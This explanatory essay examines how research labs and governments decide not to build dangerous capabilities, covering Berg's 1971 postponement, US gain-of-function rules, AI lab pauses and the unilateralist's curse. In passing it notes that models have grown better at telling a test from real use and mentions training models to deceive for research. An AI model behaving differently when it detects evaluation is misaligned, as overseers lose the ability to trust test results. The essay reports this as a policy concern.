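# How research labs decide not to pursue a capability they could build

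## What it means to forgo a capability, and when a decision has held

To forgo a capability is to choose not to research, build, publish or release something one could make. Research laboratories do this for many reasons, most of them ordinary, such as high cost or lack of demand. Sometimes a laboratory expects to gain from the work but holds back because the result might harm other people. Biologists have argued about such cases since the early 1970s, and frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general AI models of their time, now face them too.

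Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, faced such a decision in 1971. His group was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and planned to put the hybrid into *Escherichia coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. In June, Berg's graduate student Janet Mertz described the plan at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object because he feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus could spread among people. *An Absolute Good?* (Distillations magazine, 2025) describes Berg as indignant, but he asked other scientists for their views. That autumn he told his co-workers that they would postpone the *E. coli* step. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that one of those co-workers left for another university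 the next spring and the postponement became indefinite. The rest of the work went ahead, and in 1972 the group produced the first man-made DNA hybrid.

### Where a lab can stop

Berg stopped before the experiment. An AI company can stop at more points, because a frontier model takes months to make and passes through several stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes these stages. Developers first collect and clean a very large body of data. They then begin pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months while the model learns general patterns from the data. The model's weights, the numerical strengths of its internal connections, store what it has learned, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model.

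Post-training refines a model for particular uses. Much of it is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones. Developers alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. They then add software, such as a chat interface and filters that block harmful requests, and release the system to their own staff or to customers. They continue to monitor and update it afterwards. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

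A company can decline to research a technique at all, or it can postpone the training run. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, postponed a run in late 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as its developers intend, and the security around the weights. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has proposed a check in the middle of training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to document safety before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run.

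Once a company has trained a model, it can use it internally without releasing it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out different precautions for each phase. During research, the company confines models to closed computing environments. For internal use, it tests their alignment and monitors their behaviour closely, and once outsiders have access, it adds protection against misuse. Internal use is the hardest phase for outsiders to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that the public and policymakers know little about how companies build and safeguard their most advanced models, and this applies especially to systems that never leave the company.

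A lab can also build a capability and then decide not to release it. According to the Star Tribune, Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, told an audience in Minnesota that the company had done this with a face-recognition system. Tests before release can lead a lab to set conditions on the release instead of refusing it. Many companies have a safety framework, a published policy on dangerous capabilities. Some frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, fixed in advance, at which the company must add safeguards or stop. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI judged that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards for the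 release but did not cancel it.

Publication is a separate decision, since a lab may do the work and keep the results, code or weights to itself. Academic scientists give up a lot by withholding their work. Fredrickson, who directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in the later 1970s, calls priority of discovery the greatest personal reward of research, and a scientist secures it only by reporting the evidence in full for others to confirm.

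A lab can also give only some people access to a capability. With AI models this is called restricted release, but biologists had a version of it in 1971. Andrew Lewis, a young virologist at the NIH, had hybrid viruses that other laboratories wanted, but he was reluctant to share them unless the recipients acknowledged the possible hazards and agreed to take precautions. James Watson, director of Cold Spring Harbor, told Lewis the ways he could force him to hand them over. Lewis sent samples the following month. He also pressed his superiors to require a written understanding with every such shipment, and the NIH eventually adopted precautions of this kind.

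The earlier a lab stops, the less there is for anyone to steal, copy or bring back. Once pretraining is over, the weights exist, and the remaining decisions are about who gets access to them. A company that lets the public download the weights cannot recall them. Even if customers can reach a model only through a website, other developers can copy some of its capabilities by training their own models on its outputs, a method called distillation. But a lab that stops early has to guess what the work would have produced, while a lab that stops late can test the finished system. Test results before deployment do not reliably predict what happens after it, however, and models have become better at telling a test from real use.

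### Never building, and abandoning

*To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) distinguishes non-development, an organisation's decision not to build a proposed system, from abandonment, a decision to stop building or using one. Abandonment can happen at any time from early data collection to years after launch.

Whether an organisation abandons a working system or never builds one affects how long the decision is likely to last and how much anyone can find out about it. One that abandons a system still has the code, the data and the people who know how it works, so it can easily start again. Others have also seen that such a system can be built. If the system was public, its users and news reports provide further evidence. A decision not to build a system may leave only a few emails, and historians of such decisions mostly depend on participants who choose to talk, as they did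 in Berg's case.

### The tests

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects historical cases of technologies left unbuilt, and its definition is a useful starting point. In a resisted temptation, an actor could have expected substantial value from a technology and did not pursue it, because of concerns about downsides that would not directly affect that actor. Three questions about any case follow from this. A fourth concerns what happened later:

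1. Could the lab have built it, with the skill and money it had?
2. Would the lab have gained, whether in revenue, reputation or scientific priority?
3. Did it refrain because of harm to others?
4. Did it keep to the decision when the price rose or a rival moved?

A decision has held when the answer to all four questions is yes. A decision that has not yet come under pressure has neither held nor failed. A lab can keep its decision while somebody else builds the same capability, so whether the capability stayed out of the world is a separate question.

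Berg almost certainly could have gone on. Within about a year his group had spliced *E. coli* genes into SV40, which was the harder part. He also had something to gain, since others got the credit for first cloning genes in bacteria. His motive is less clear. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* differs from Fredrickson's account. It says that Berg had not planned to put his hybrids into bacteria deliberately, and that he held off because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe. In that version he gave up less, and partly for his own protection. But Pollack's objection was about the wider population as well as the laboratory, and Berg went on to organise a conference on the hazards, so concern for others seems to have been at least a large part of his motive.

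Berg's decision soon came under pressure. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, also at Stanford, and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, used a single enzyme to join bacterial genes and inserted them into *E. coli*, where they multiplied. A student in Berg's laboratory worked with them on cloning frog genes without telling him. Berg still did not take up the postponed experiment, and in July 1974 he and other scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to defer several kinds of experiment, including those that linked DNA from animal viruses to bacterial plasmids (small rings of DNA that can pass between bacteria). His decision held, although his co-worker's departure had made it easier to keep.

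Berg's decision to give up his experiment did not stop others from gaining the capability. The simplified method, he said, "made it possible for anybody to do anything", and scientists began to ring him for materials for experiments whose dangers they had not considered. His own group had contributed to this by carrying on with neighbouring work. Boyer's laboratory had isolated the enzyme, but Mertz, in Berg's group, discovered that it left "sticky" ends on the DNA it cut, so that pieces from different sources would join. This made experiments of the kind Berg had given up much easier for everyone. However, Cohen and Boyer's first hybrids carried genes for antibiotic resistance rather than genes from a tumour virus, so the first organism made was not the one Pollack had feared.

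### When something else passes for restraint

OpenAI's closure of Sora was a business decision that could look like an ethical one. Sora, an app for making and sharing short AI-generated videos, caused alarm in Hollywood and elsewhere after its launch in September 2025. When OpenAI announced the closure in March 2026, the headline of Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) mentioned the concerns about deepfakes, which are convincing fake videos of real people. A reader might have concluded that OpenAI had given way to its critics.

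OpenAI said it wanted to narrow its focus and save staff and computing power, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). Sora's downloads had fallen 45% by January. The app was losing roughly $1 million a day, and its daily users had dropped to less than half of a peak of about a million, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* on DeepLearning.AI. The Sora team had proposed training a new video model, but the cost led the company to cancel video generation altogether. OpenAI lost a $1 billion investment that Disney had agreed to make as part of a licensing deal, but it wanted the chips for coding and business products. It could build the capability but saw too little gain in it, and it did not cite harm to others as a reason.

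A lab can also cite cost when other reasons existed. Stanford took its language model Alpaca offline in 2023. Critics had concerns about misinformation, but Chappidi and Singh note that the university's spokesperson mentioned only the cost of maintaining it. An announcement is weak evidence of motive, whether it cites cost or another reason. Internal documents and testimony from people who were present for the decision are stronger evidence.

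Lack of skill is harder to detect, because few organisations disclose it. One practitioner told Chappidi and Singh about an in-house language model that was meant to compete with industry models. The organisation had too little data and worried about getting enough computing power, the model did not perform well enough, and buying an existing tool was easier. The organisation could truthfully say it had chosen not to build its own model, but that choice should not count as forgoing the capability.

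### Why organisations drop AI systems

Nobody knows precisely how common each kind of reason is. Chappidi and Singh made the first serious attempt to compare them across AI projects at every stage. They first reviewed academic papers, journalism and industry reports, and identified six groups of reasons: ethical concerns, feedback from users and other affected people, technical problems in development, organisational dynamics, shortage of resources, and law. They then gathered real cases from two sources.

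One of Chappidi and Singh's sources was a public database of AI incidents and controversies, which had 2,109 entries in October 2025. They searched the organisations' recorded responses for words such as "suspension" and "withdrawal" and found 143 entries. They removed 52 that did not involve an AI system or in which the organisation had not actually abandoned the system, which left 91 abandoned systems. Organisations had dropped 77 of these (85%) after deployment and about 5% at the proposal stage. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the 91 cases and a shortage of resources to 4.

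These figures don't represent AI development in general, because people usually add an entry to such a database when a system has caused public trouble. A system that nobody built rarely causes any, and a company's budget problems seldom reach the press. Chappidi and Singh expected the result for this reason.

Their other source was a survey of practitioners, whom they recruited through professional networks. It produced 28 usable responses. These described 12 abandoned systems, and 5 more that the respondents thought their organisations should have abandoned but did not. The reasons look very different here:

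| Reason contributing to abandonment | Incident database (91 cases) | Survey (17 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Technical problems in development | 23 | 14 |
| Shortage of resources | 4 | 9 |

Respondents could choose several reasons for each system, so the counts do not show which one was decisive. A few database counts also vary within the paper, whose text gives 26 cases with technical problems while its summary table gives 23. Seventeen cases from volunteers are far too few to give a rate for any industry. They are also mostly modest projects, such as a tool for spotting fraudulent cryptocurrency users, and are weak evidence about frontier AI companies. A larger survey would only partly help, because organisations keep fewer records of projects they drop and practitioners are less inclined to report them. Even in this survey, which asked directly about abandonment,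 people described 23 systems that they thought worth building.

Most respondents reported having no set process for deciding whether to build a system. Toolkits for responsible AI development seldom fill this gap, because most are based on the assumption that the project will go ahead. A team with doubts therefore has no obvious time to raise them and no agreed grounds for stopping.

Dropped systems also come back often. Many of the database entries that Chappidi and Singh excluded were of this kind. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but carried on in Pittsburgh. Malta stopped a video surveillance programme and years later appointed a new board to oversee it. HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, removed facial analysis from its product and kept selling the rest. Many of the surveyed practitioners expected their organisations to return to abandoned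 projects, and the conditions they named were mostly practical, such as "more time" or "better employee bandwidth".

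## Reviewing dangerous research before it starts: the practice in biology

Unlike most of the practitioners in Chappidi and Singh's survey, biologists who use US federal money to work with dangerous pathogens have a set process for deciding whether to go ahead. They must describe a proposed experiment, and other people then decide whether it is too dangerous to fund.

The process covers dual-use research, which is legitimate work whose results someone could also use to do serious harm. Most of the debate has been about gain-of-function research. Broadly, this means any experiment that gives an organism new or stronger properties, but in this debate it usually means experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous.

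### What triggers a review

In 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. The committee named seven kinds of "experiments of concern" that it thought reviewers should discuss before the work began. These were experiments that would:

- make a vaccine ineffective;
- make a pathogen resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
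- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent;
- make a pathogen spread more easily;
- change the range of hosts a pathogen can infect;
- help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection;
- help someone turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon.

Eight years later, in March 2012, the federal government adopted a formal policy of this kind, after two research groups had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The policy listed seven experimental effects, similar to those on the 2004 list, and 15 agents and toxins. A project needed special review only if it involved at least one of each. A second policy, in 2014, required universities and other institutions to conduct their own reviews.

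In 2017 the government added a further review for the few projects expected to create, transfer or use "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". A potential pandemic pathogen is one likely to spread widely among people and make many of them seriously ill. It counts as enhanced if someone has made it more transmissible or more virulent.

The policy of May 2024 merged these rules into one with two categories. Category 1, dual-use research of concern, covered work with agents on a longer list if it could be expected to produce any of nine outcomes, most of them similar to those of 2004. Category 2 covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential and had no fixed list of agents. Research in either category needed approval from the institution and the funder, and Category 2 research also needed a department-level government review. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*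 reported that more studies would need special review than before, though fewer than under a draft that had alarmed many scientists the previous year.

### How reviewers screen a proposal

The researcher first compares the planned work with the categories. A committee at their institution then reviews the proposal. Institutions have biosafety committees for work with altered genetic material, and the 2014 policy added "institutional review entities" for dual-use research. If a project falls into a category, the researcher and the institution's reviewers write a plan to reduce the risk.

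The funder reviews the project next. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the procedures of the Department of Health and Human Services. The department includes the NIH, the world's largest public funder of biomedical research. Outside scientists judge the merit of each NIH proposal and its hazards, including whether staff training and containment are adequate. They can recommend refusal if the work could endanger the public. NIH staff then check any proposal likely to be funded against a list of risks. The NIH does not fund a project that the institution's own committee has not approved.

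The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the NIH, has a committee for research on potential pandemic pathogens. From 2017, this committee decided which proposals needed extra review by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The committee let researchers with such proposals go through that review, change or remove the risky part, or submit a new proposal. The HHS panel weighed risks against benefits and advised the funder, but its advice was not binding, as The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says* noted.

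At each step the reviewers can approve the work, refuse it, or require changes such as tighter containment or a different experimental design. Some agencies refuse whole classes of work. The department's office for emergency preparedness, for example, told the GAO that it does not fund gain-of-function research. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration, by contrast, said their agency had never turned down a pathogen project because of research risks.

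Nobody outside the government can work out how often review changes or stops a project. The NIH supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the listed agents between late 2017 and mid-2024. The department does not publish how many others it refused or altered because of risk, and the GAO recommended that it start.

### The 2014 pause and the panel that replaced it

In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped funding some gain-of-function work while it considered new rules. The pause applied to experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. (SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses.) Agencies could make exceptions for work urgently needed for public health or national security.

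The pause lasted until December 2017. When it ended, Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, said it had halted 21 projects and that the NIH had since exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. So almost half of the affected projects went ahead before the government had settled the rules. The first definition had been broad enough to include some MERS work meant to help researchers test drugs and vaccines against a disease that was already killing people.

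The departmental panel took over in 2017. It reviewed four projects in seven years. ASPR's *Research Reviews*, published by the preparedness office that ran the panel, records what happened to each:

| Referred to the panel | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | How H7N9 bird flu might come to spread through the air | Funded with changes |
| 2018 | Spread of bird flu viruses among mammals | Funded with changes |
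| 2019 | A programme of influenza research centres | Risky part not funded, the rest funded |
| 2024 | Not made public | Nothing funded |

The panel had some effect, since no project went through as first proposed. But only four projects reached it, compared with hundreds that involved listed agents. The gap is partly because most work with a listed agent could never start a pandemic. Some researchers probably also removed the risky part when NIAID offered them the choice, so their projects never reached the panel. However, a panel can only judge what the funder sends it. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) found that the department's policy left it unclear how officials reviewed and approved such proposals, and that gaps in the policy could let this kind of research escape oversight.

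In 2022 scientists at Boston University altered the virus that causes COVID-19 and tested it on mice. The NIH rebuked the university for not asking permission, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022). The university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself and had no duty to ask. The altered virus turned out to be less lethal than the original strain, but the review was supposed to take place before the experiments, when the result was still unknown.

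The other dispute is about the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, sets out the critics' case that NIAID continued to fund gain-of-function work on SARS-like viruses there during the pause, and that the departmental panel never examined the work after 2017. NIH officials maintained that the experiments did not meet the definition in the rules. Both sides largely agree on which experiments took place, and mostly disagree about whether the results were foreseeable enough to count. A funder that wants a project to continue has a reason to read the definition narrowly.

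### From review to prohibition

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump directed officials by executive order to replace it and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), who studied how biosafety practitioners judged the policy, describe it as quickly rescinded.

The order defined dangerous research by its results, such as greater transmissibility, together with the possibility of "significant societal consequences". These results resembled those in the older dual-use rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* noted that it was unclear whether the old distinction between dual-use and gain-of-function work would remain. Under that distinction, most dual-use projects could continue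 with safeguards.

The NIH stopped accepting new applications for dangerous gain-of-function research on 7 May. On 18 June it said it would end its support for such research in countries of concern or with poor oversight, and suspend the rest. It gave researchers until the end of the month to report any of their work that might qualify.

NIAID staff listed the projects that might meet the definition, judged which ones did, and submitted a shorter list. The NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, ordered them to submit the full list for a pause. In a statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, the NIH called the staff's assessment inappropriate, even though a reviewer's job is to separate dangerous projects from those that only resemble them.

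The NIH suspended more than 40 awards, and Memoli's letter to the White House flagged 172 more for possible suspension. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among those suspended. Tuberculosis is an odd disease to make up half of a list meant to prevent a new pandemic because, although it kills very large numbers of people, it spreads slowly and existing drugs can cure most cases.

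The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came more than a year later. It is dated 20 July 2026 and supersedes the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It bars federal money for research that seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes, if the research could also have "significant negative societal consequences". Most of the outcomes repeat the 2004 categories. The additions include making a host population more susceptible and bringing back an extinct or eradicated agent. The ban also covers mirror organisms, which are built from mirror images of life's usual molecules. The policy has no list of agents, so in principle it can apply to research on any pathogen.

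Work that might produce one of these outcomes counts as "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research and goes through a longer version of the old process. The researcher must declare in writing whether the proposal qualifies. If it might, the researcher and a committee of at least five experts at the institution write an initial analysis of risks and benefits. If the funder is interested, the researcher and committee add a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risk. A single outside body that serves all federal agencies then has about 90 days to advise the funder.

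The 2017 panel could approve an experiment that made a pandemic pathogen more dangerous if the benefits seemed worth the risk, and it did so for the two bird flu projects. Under the new policy, the outside body has to make sure that the work does not meet the definition of dangerous research, so the plan must include enough changes to the experiment to take it outside that definition. Under a footnote, however, reviewers must still weigh a project's value for vaccines and drugs against its possible harm.

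By mid-November 2026 the new system was still not running. The executive order's suspension stays in force until the agencies have issued their own guidance and the outside body exists. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirmed that the projects flagged in 2025 remain paused until then. The body was due by 18 October and the guidance by 17 November, although another passage of the policy gives agencies until mid-January. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes that includes notices up to 16 November, told institutions to watch for the guidance. The preparedness office has said that a federally funded research centre will run the outside body and that details will follow. By mid-November, most of the suspended researchers had waited about 17 months for an individual review of their projects.

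### Where review binds and where it leaks

Biologists have to accept review mainly because they need government money before they can start. Their universities also risk losing many other federal grants. Under the 2026 policy, an institution that commits a violation can lose its current funding and be ineligible for new life-sciences funding for up to five years. Grant terms will also make compliance a condition of payment under the False Claims Act, the federal law against defrauding the government, so a false declaration could lead to a lawsuit.

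Biological experiments are also easier to review because each one is fairly distinct. A proposal names the organism, the change and the purpose, and experts can often predict roughly what will happen. Reviewers can remove one experiment and let the rest of a project continue, as they did with the influenza centres in 2019. During the 2014 pause, funding for the two bird flu projects had similarly shifted to safer work. A researcher who loses one experiment but keeps the grant has less reason to fight the decision.

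Privately funded research is the largest gap in oversight. An institution that takes federal funds must report dangerous work paid for by others, but the policy only "strongly" encourages institutions without federal funds to follow equivalent procedures. The policy acknowledges that stopping all such research in the United States would take a new law. The GAO has repeatedly recommended creating a single federal body to assess the risks of high-containment laboratories, including those of privately funded work, but as of December 2025 nobody had created one.

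The new US policy forbids federal money for life-sciences research in countries of concern and requires safety checks on such research in other foreign countries. A laboratory denied US money can continue with its own government's support, and US officials then know less about what it does.

The process also depends on researchers to report their own work, although they have the most to gain from calling it harmless. They may also fail to foresee a result. The 2026 policy therefore requires researchers to halt work that may have become dangerous and report it within 24 hours, and lets the outside body audit up to a quarter of all negative declarations each year. Earlier policies had no comparable audit.

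A list of 15 agents let researchers tell in minutes whether a project was covered, but it left out dangerous experiments on unlisted viruses. A broader definition based on outcomes can cover those experiments, but people can disagree about which projects it includes, as the dispute over NIAID's shortened list showed. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter controls, as saying that the ways officials might apply the new policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive".

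### The cost of delay

Many microbiologists object that such rules delay work that protects people. In a letter it led in July 2025, the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) argued that the suspensions made it harder to develop treatments and diagnostics, and did not account for the scrutiny the projects had already passed. After the 2026 policy, ASM's strategy chief, Allen Segal, said the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting research, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

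The two bird flu projects show how long the delay can be. Scientific reviewers approved them in 2013, the pause held them up in 2014, and NIAID released the money for the disputed experiments in 2019. By then the panel had concluded that no safer method could answer the same questions equally well. The researchers waited more than four years for permission to do much the same work, with some changes.

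Defenders of the ban reply that an escaped pandemic virus could kill millions of people who never agreed to the risk, a far greater harm than delaying a vaccine study. The NIH's director, Jayanta Bhattacharya, made this case when he announced the policy in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), describing research that can "significantly endanger American lives". The policy exempts the development of essential medical products and allows a 30-day review in an emergency.

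The strength of the objection depends partly on what the research has achieved, and experts disagree about that. Of the eight experts the GAO interviewed, seven said that gain-of-function research of concern had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but the eight split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines or treatments. Seven also agreed that it posed safety and security risks. The GAO found no outbreak in the literature it reviewed that had definitely come from such work, although one expert was convinced that COVID-19 had.

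The reply is convincing for the few experiments that could produce a pandemic virus, because their practical benefits are uncertain and an accident could be irreversible. It is much weaker for the 2025 suspensions, because few tuberculosis studies carry a risk of that size and a quick review could have let the harmless ones resume within months.

### What can be screened in AI

A biologist who wants to make a virus more transmissible has to propose the experiment first, which gives reviewers a chance to refuse it. An AI model can learn to break into computers without anyone proposing it, so reviewers have no proposal to refuse. Many abilities improve together during pretraining, and developers find out how far a particular one has come when they test the model, as OpenAI did with Astra's hacking ability.

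Biology's rule would flag almost every pretraining run for a larger frontier model. Under the 2026 policy, an experiment has the potential for a dangerous outcome if experts would expect that outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", and experts would now expect almost any such model to be better at finding security flaws. The reviewer couldn't cut out just the dangerous part, as the panel did with the influenza centres, because much of the same training also makes the model better at ordinary programming. The reviewer would instead be deciding whether the company should train a more capable model at all, or how well it must protect one. OpenAI's proposal that developers document safety before continuing a reinforcement-learning run comes closer to a usable review, because developers can test the partly trained model first.

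Some AI projects do look like biological experiments. They have a stated purpose, a particular dataset or method, and a date before which nothing has happened. Reviewers could screen projects such as:

- training a specialised biological model on data about dangerous viruses;
- adding training tasks whose purpose is to teach a general model to attack computer systems;
- removing a model's safeguards to measure the worst it could do;
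- training a model to deceive people so that researchers can study deception;
- building a system to identify faces or predict crime.

For each of these, a reviewer can ask what the work is for, whether a safer version would answer the same question, and who will have access to the result. The second and third kinds of work would often take place inside a company, where outsiders would have more trouble seeing them, but the company could describe them in advance just as easily.

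US biosecurity policy places few restrictions on AI work in biology. It does not prohibit purely computational work, even to design a new biological agent, unless a country or entity of concern is involved. The White House will instead convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in the life sciences, as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported. Review begins when somebody proposes to make the agent. This ties the rule to an identifiable experiment, but a published or stolen design could reach a laboratory that never applies for federal money.

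Stanford University has tried reviewing AI research before it starts. Universities have boards that protect the human subjects of research, but under US regulations those boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings. Much AI research also involves no human subjects in the legal sense. A group of Stanford researchers therefore set up the Ethics and Society Review in 2020 with the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which gives grants to Stanford staff.

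Applicants submit a short statement with their proposal, describing the harm their project could do to society, how they might reduce it and how they have built those measures into the research. The institute first judges the proposals on merit and sends the promising ones to a panel of academics from several fields. The panel comments on the statement and, if it has serious concerns, asks the researchers to respond or revise the plan. The institute releases the money only when the process is complete.

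Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who designed the review, reported on its first year in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2021. The panel had considered 41 proposals. The problems it raised most often were harm to minority groups, failure to involve a wide enough range of people in the research, dual use, and datasets that represented some groups poorly. Of the participating researchers surveyed, 58% said the process had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again.

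These results suggest that review can change AI projects with little burden while the plans are still flexible. They are weaker evidence that review prevents harm. The figures were self-reported by researchers whose grants depended on the process they were asked about. The panel was also set up more to improve projects than to reject them, so the survey provides little evidence of how the panel would handle a team determined to build something the panel thought should not exist.

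The Stanford review, like the NIH's, has power because researchers want the grant. A frontier AI company pays for its own training runs out of revenue and investment, so no grant-maker can withhold the money. A review panel inside the company has only the authority that its management or board gives it.

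## Estimating whether holding back would change the outcome

A lab that can refuse a project may still doubt that refusing would achieve anything, usually because it expects someone else to build the capability. This argument depends on several things the lab can estimate separately: how far ahead it is, how fast others could follow, whether its own work shows them how, and, if it stopped, what benefits people would lose and who would lead.

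### How much delay one lab can cause

Suppose a lab could finish a capability in January and its nearest rival is on course to finish in May. If the lab holds back and the rival carries on as planned, the capability arrives four months later. A lab acting alone can therefore delay a capability by at most its lead, and a lab that is not ahead can't delay it at all. A temporary pause also delays it by no more than the length of the pause, so a six-week postponement like Anthropic's in late 2026 could delay a capability by at most six weeks.

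This limit assumes that the rival does not react. But the rival might be ready by May only because it can learn from the lab's own work. Once the lab releases a system, rivals know that such a system is possible and can train on its outputs. If the lab publishes its method, they also avoid failed experiments. Without that help the rival might need until September, and holding back would then delay the capability by eight months. A lab that judges its lead by how fast rivals matched its last release will underestimate how long its silence would delay them. The lab also has to withhold related work, which may otherwise help rivals, as the discovery of sticky ends in Berg's laboratory did.

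A lab's refusal can also slow other labs if their managers take it as a warning or their staff demand the same restraint. Or it can speed them up, because a rival may hire the researchers who wanted to continue, or win the customers and investors the lab has turned away.

Sometimes several groups are so close to the same discovery that one group's silence would barely delay it. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it used, which meant that a chain reaction, and so a bomb, might be possible. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) recounts that he vowed to tell nobody. He correctly assumed that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. When war broke out, he told colleagues because he feared that Germany would build the bomb first.

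The leading AI companies have also developed similar capabilities at about the same time. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the US government had suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it. Both happened within about two months. If only one company had held back, the other would probably have had similar capabilities soon afterwards.

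If a lab holds back and a rival builds the capability later, the benefits and the harm are delayed equally. So a lab that thinks holding back would achieve nothing, because a rival is only weeks behind, cannot also claim that holding back would deprive the public of much. The lab itself may lose more, since customers who go to the rival may stay there.

Who takes the lead next matters if some developers are more careful than others. American labs and policymakers fear that a unilateral slowdown would give China the lead, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI and should not squander their large advantage in computing power. This argument is much stronger against a slowdown by every American company than against one company's refusal to build a capability. If one American company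 stops, the next in line is probably another American company, as the case of GPT-5.6 suggests.

### The unilateralist's curse

The chance that someone goes ahead with a harmful project rises with the number of labs able to do it, even if all of them mean well. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. In their model, several agents each estimate a project's value to the common good, with some random error. Any agent can start the project alone, so it goes ahead if the most optimistic one thinks it worthwhile. This resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value wins it and pays too much.

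Suppose that N labs could build a harmful system, and that each wrongly judges it safe with probability p, independently of the others. Each lab refuses with probability 1 − p, so all of them refuse with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one builds the system is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each lab independently has a 10% chance of building the capability, the chance that at least one builds it is 10% with one lab, 41% with five and 88% with twenty. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, each agent has about a 16% chance of misjudging the project, and with four agents the chance that at least one misjudges it is about 50%.

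The formula also gives the effect of one lab's refusal. If one of five such labs rules the project out for good, the chance that somebody builds it falls from 41% to 34%. If one of twenty does, the chance falls only from 88% to 86%.

A lab that is the only one willing to pursue a project should suspect that it has made a mistake. In an invented example, a project is equally likely to be harmful or safe, and each of five labs has a one in ten chance of misjudging it either way. Four labs refuse and one is willing. Only one lab is wrong if the project is harmful, but four are wrong if it is safe, so the odds that it is harmful are 729 to 1. Even if each lab is wrong three times in ten, the odds are about 13 to 1. However, the willing lab should count only refusals based on harm, since a lab that refused because of cost or lack of skill has given no opinion on the danger.

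A lab often cannot see what the others have decided. Bostrom and colleagues advise it to assume that its own estimate of the project's value is the highest, and to go ahead only if the project still looks worthwhile. They calculate how much caution this requires when the project's true value and the errors in estimating it both follow a standard normal distribution. A single agent should act on any estimate above zero. With two agents the estimate should be above 0.54, and with four it should be above 1, which is the size of a typical error.

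They also suggest that agents share their data and reasoning, or accept a majority vote among those able to carry out the project, even if they still disagree. Such a vote can be biased towards going ahead, because a lab that thought the work too dangerous may never have developed the ability to do it, and so would have no vote.

All these calculations depend on the labs' errors being independent. Frontier AI companies hire from the same pool of researchers and use similar tests, so one faulty test could mislead all of them. If their errors always coincided, the chance that at least one of twenty went ahead would be 10%, the same as for a single lab. Agreement among them would also be weaker evidence, because twenty labs relying on one test have in effect made one judgement. Competition also undermines the assumption of independence, because once one lab starts, the others have a reason to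 follow, whatever they think of the danger.

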